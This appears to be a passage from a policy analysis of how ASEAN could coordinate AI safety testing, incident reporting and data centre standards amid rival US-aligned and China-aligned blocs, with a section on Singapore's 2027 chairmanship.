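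Nobody in the region has tried this yet, so the only evidence is the overlap between national rules. The idea has some political support. At a forum in September 2026, Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said countries with different regulations could agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

Shared testing has a better record. In Singapore's January 2026 challenge, people from Laos and Vietnam, whose governments later signed up to WAICO, attacked the same simulated apps as people from the Philippines, which later joined Pax Silica. This suggests that rival memberships need not prevent technical cooperation, at least on models that anyone can use. Cooperation on unreleased models would be harder, since developers and their home governments would care much more about who got access.

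The third possibility is a regional minimum standard for data centres. ASEAN's digital ministers have already adopted a guide to sustainable data centre development, which Malaysia initiated. It covers efficiency and the environment, but it shows that governments competing for the same investors can agree on a text about data centres. They could add a chapter on protecting model weights, identifying large customers and giving notice of very large training runs.

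Officials in Manila or Bangkok who have no AI specialists could use a voluntary chapter as a ready-made draft when writing permit conditions. It would not stop an operator from choosing the country with the least demanding conditions.

### How coordination could undermine them

The evidence that ASEAN's coordination is weak is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Vietnam passed a binding law after ASEAN had published two voluntary guides, and Malaysia is preparing its own. Vietnam's law is a counterexample to an objection critics might raise, that a voluntary regional text discourages stricter national rules because a government can tell its parliament that it already meets the ASEAN standard. Brunei drew on ASEAN's text for its own guide. In these cases the regional text either made no difference or helped modestly.

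The least willing member can still limit anything that needs the consent of all eleven. A government that hopes to attract a data centre can weaken a shared rule by declining to agree, and usually does not have to explain itself in public. ASEAN's leaders avoided that argument over AI SAFE by making it voluntary from the start. The drawback is that members acting through the network can ask no more of a developer than the most reluctant member will accept, though willing members can ask for more in their own names.

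A safety label without checks could do more damage. A company might advertise its chatbot as consistent with ASEAN AI SAFE, and a hospital in Cebu might take this as proof that someone had tested it. No company is known to have done so, and the network has no certificate to misuse. But officials have already been generous in describing it. Kao called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network before it had opened. He also spoke of a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, this would mean halting work on the most capable systems, but ASEAN has not asked any developer to stop work.

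The network could avoid the problem by publishing only what someone has checked. For example, it could list the model, the languages, the number of prompts and the share of acceptable answers. It could also refuse to let companies use its name in advertising. It would need very little authority to do this.

Competition for investment has probably affected national rules more than regional ones. Vietnam cut its planned obligations for general-purpose models while it was trying to attract AI companies. Two days before its AI law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Vietnam brought the law into force on time but gave systems already in use at least a year to comply. One government can therefore resist such a request, but it has to do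 so alone against companies that can lobby together.

Kashyap argues that countries that give companies more time should say what suppliers must disclose in the meantime, what records institutions must keep and who must respond when a model changes or fails. A common ASEAN list of these requirements would make it harder for companies to seek easier terms in a neighbouring country. It would also suit members that are not ready for a full AI law, because a bank regulator or a health ministry could adopt it for its own sector.

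Rival standards are a future danger, as neither Pax Silica nor WAICO appears to have published a safety test for frontier models yet. If both do, a Chinese developer could show Laos a WAICO certificate while an American developer shows the Philippines one from a Pax Silica working group. Buyers would then have no way to compare the two models. Each government would also face pressure to accept its own side's certificate, particularly if Washington acts on its draft letter about "duplicative" initiatives.

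ASEAN could reduce this risk by testing American and Chinese models with the same prompts and publishing the results. It is well placed to do this because its members buy from both countries. An institute in Washington would be accused of bias if it reported weak safeguards in a Chinese model, as would a Chinese institute that criticised an American one. A joint report by Singapore and Malaysia, one of which is in Pax Silica and the other outside it, would be harder to dismiss as biased.

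### Singapore's year in the chair

Singapore takes over from the Philippines as ASEAN chair in 2027 and can put these ideas on the agenda. Its stated priorities are mainly economic. Digital minister Josephine Teo said in June 2026 that Singapore would bring more small companies, workers and governments together to use AI better (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). She also promised to align members' approaches to AI governance and to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits. She argued that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and should focus on being able to govern it and choose their own partners.

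Singapore has been more ambitious outside ASEAN. At the United Nations in September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). If Singapore wants other regions to accept common tests, ASEAN is an obvious place to show that they work.

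Because Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, governments that have signed up to WAICO may suspect that its proposals on data centres or chips come from Washington. Singapore could start with fraud and incident reporting, since fraud and AI incidents threaten people in Vientiane as much as in Manila, and present the proposals jointly with Malaysia, which hosts AI SAFE. The chair sets ASEAN's agenda for only a year, so the two governments would need to have the secretariat staffed and its first reports published before the next chair takes over in 2028.
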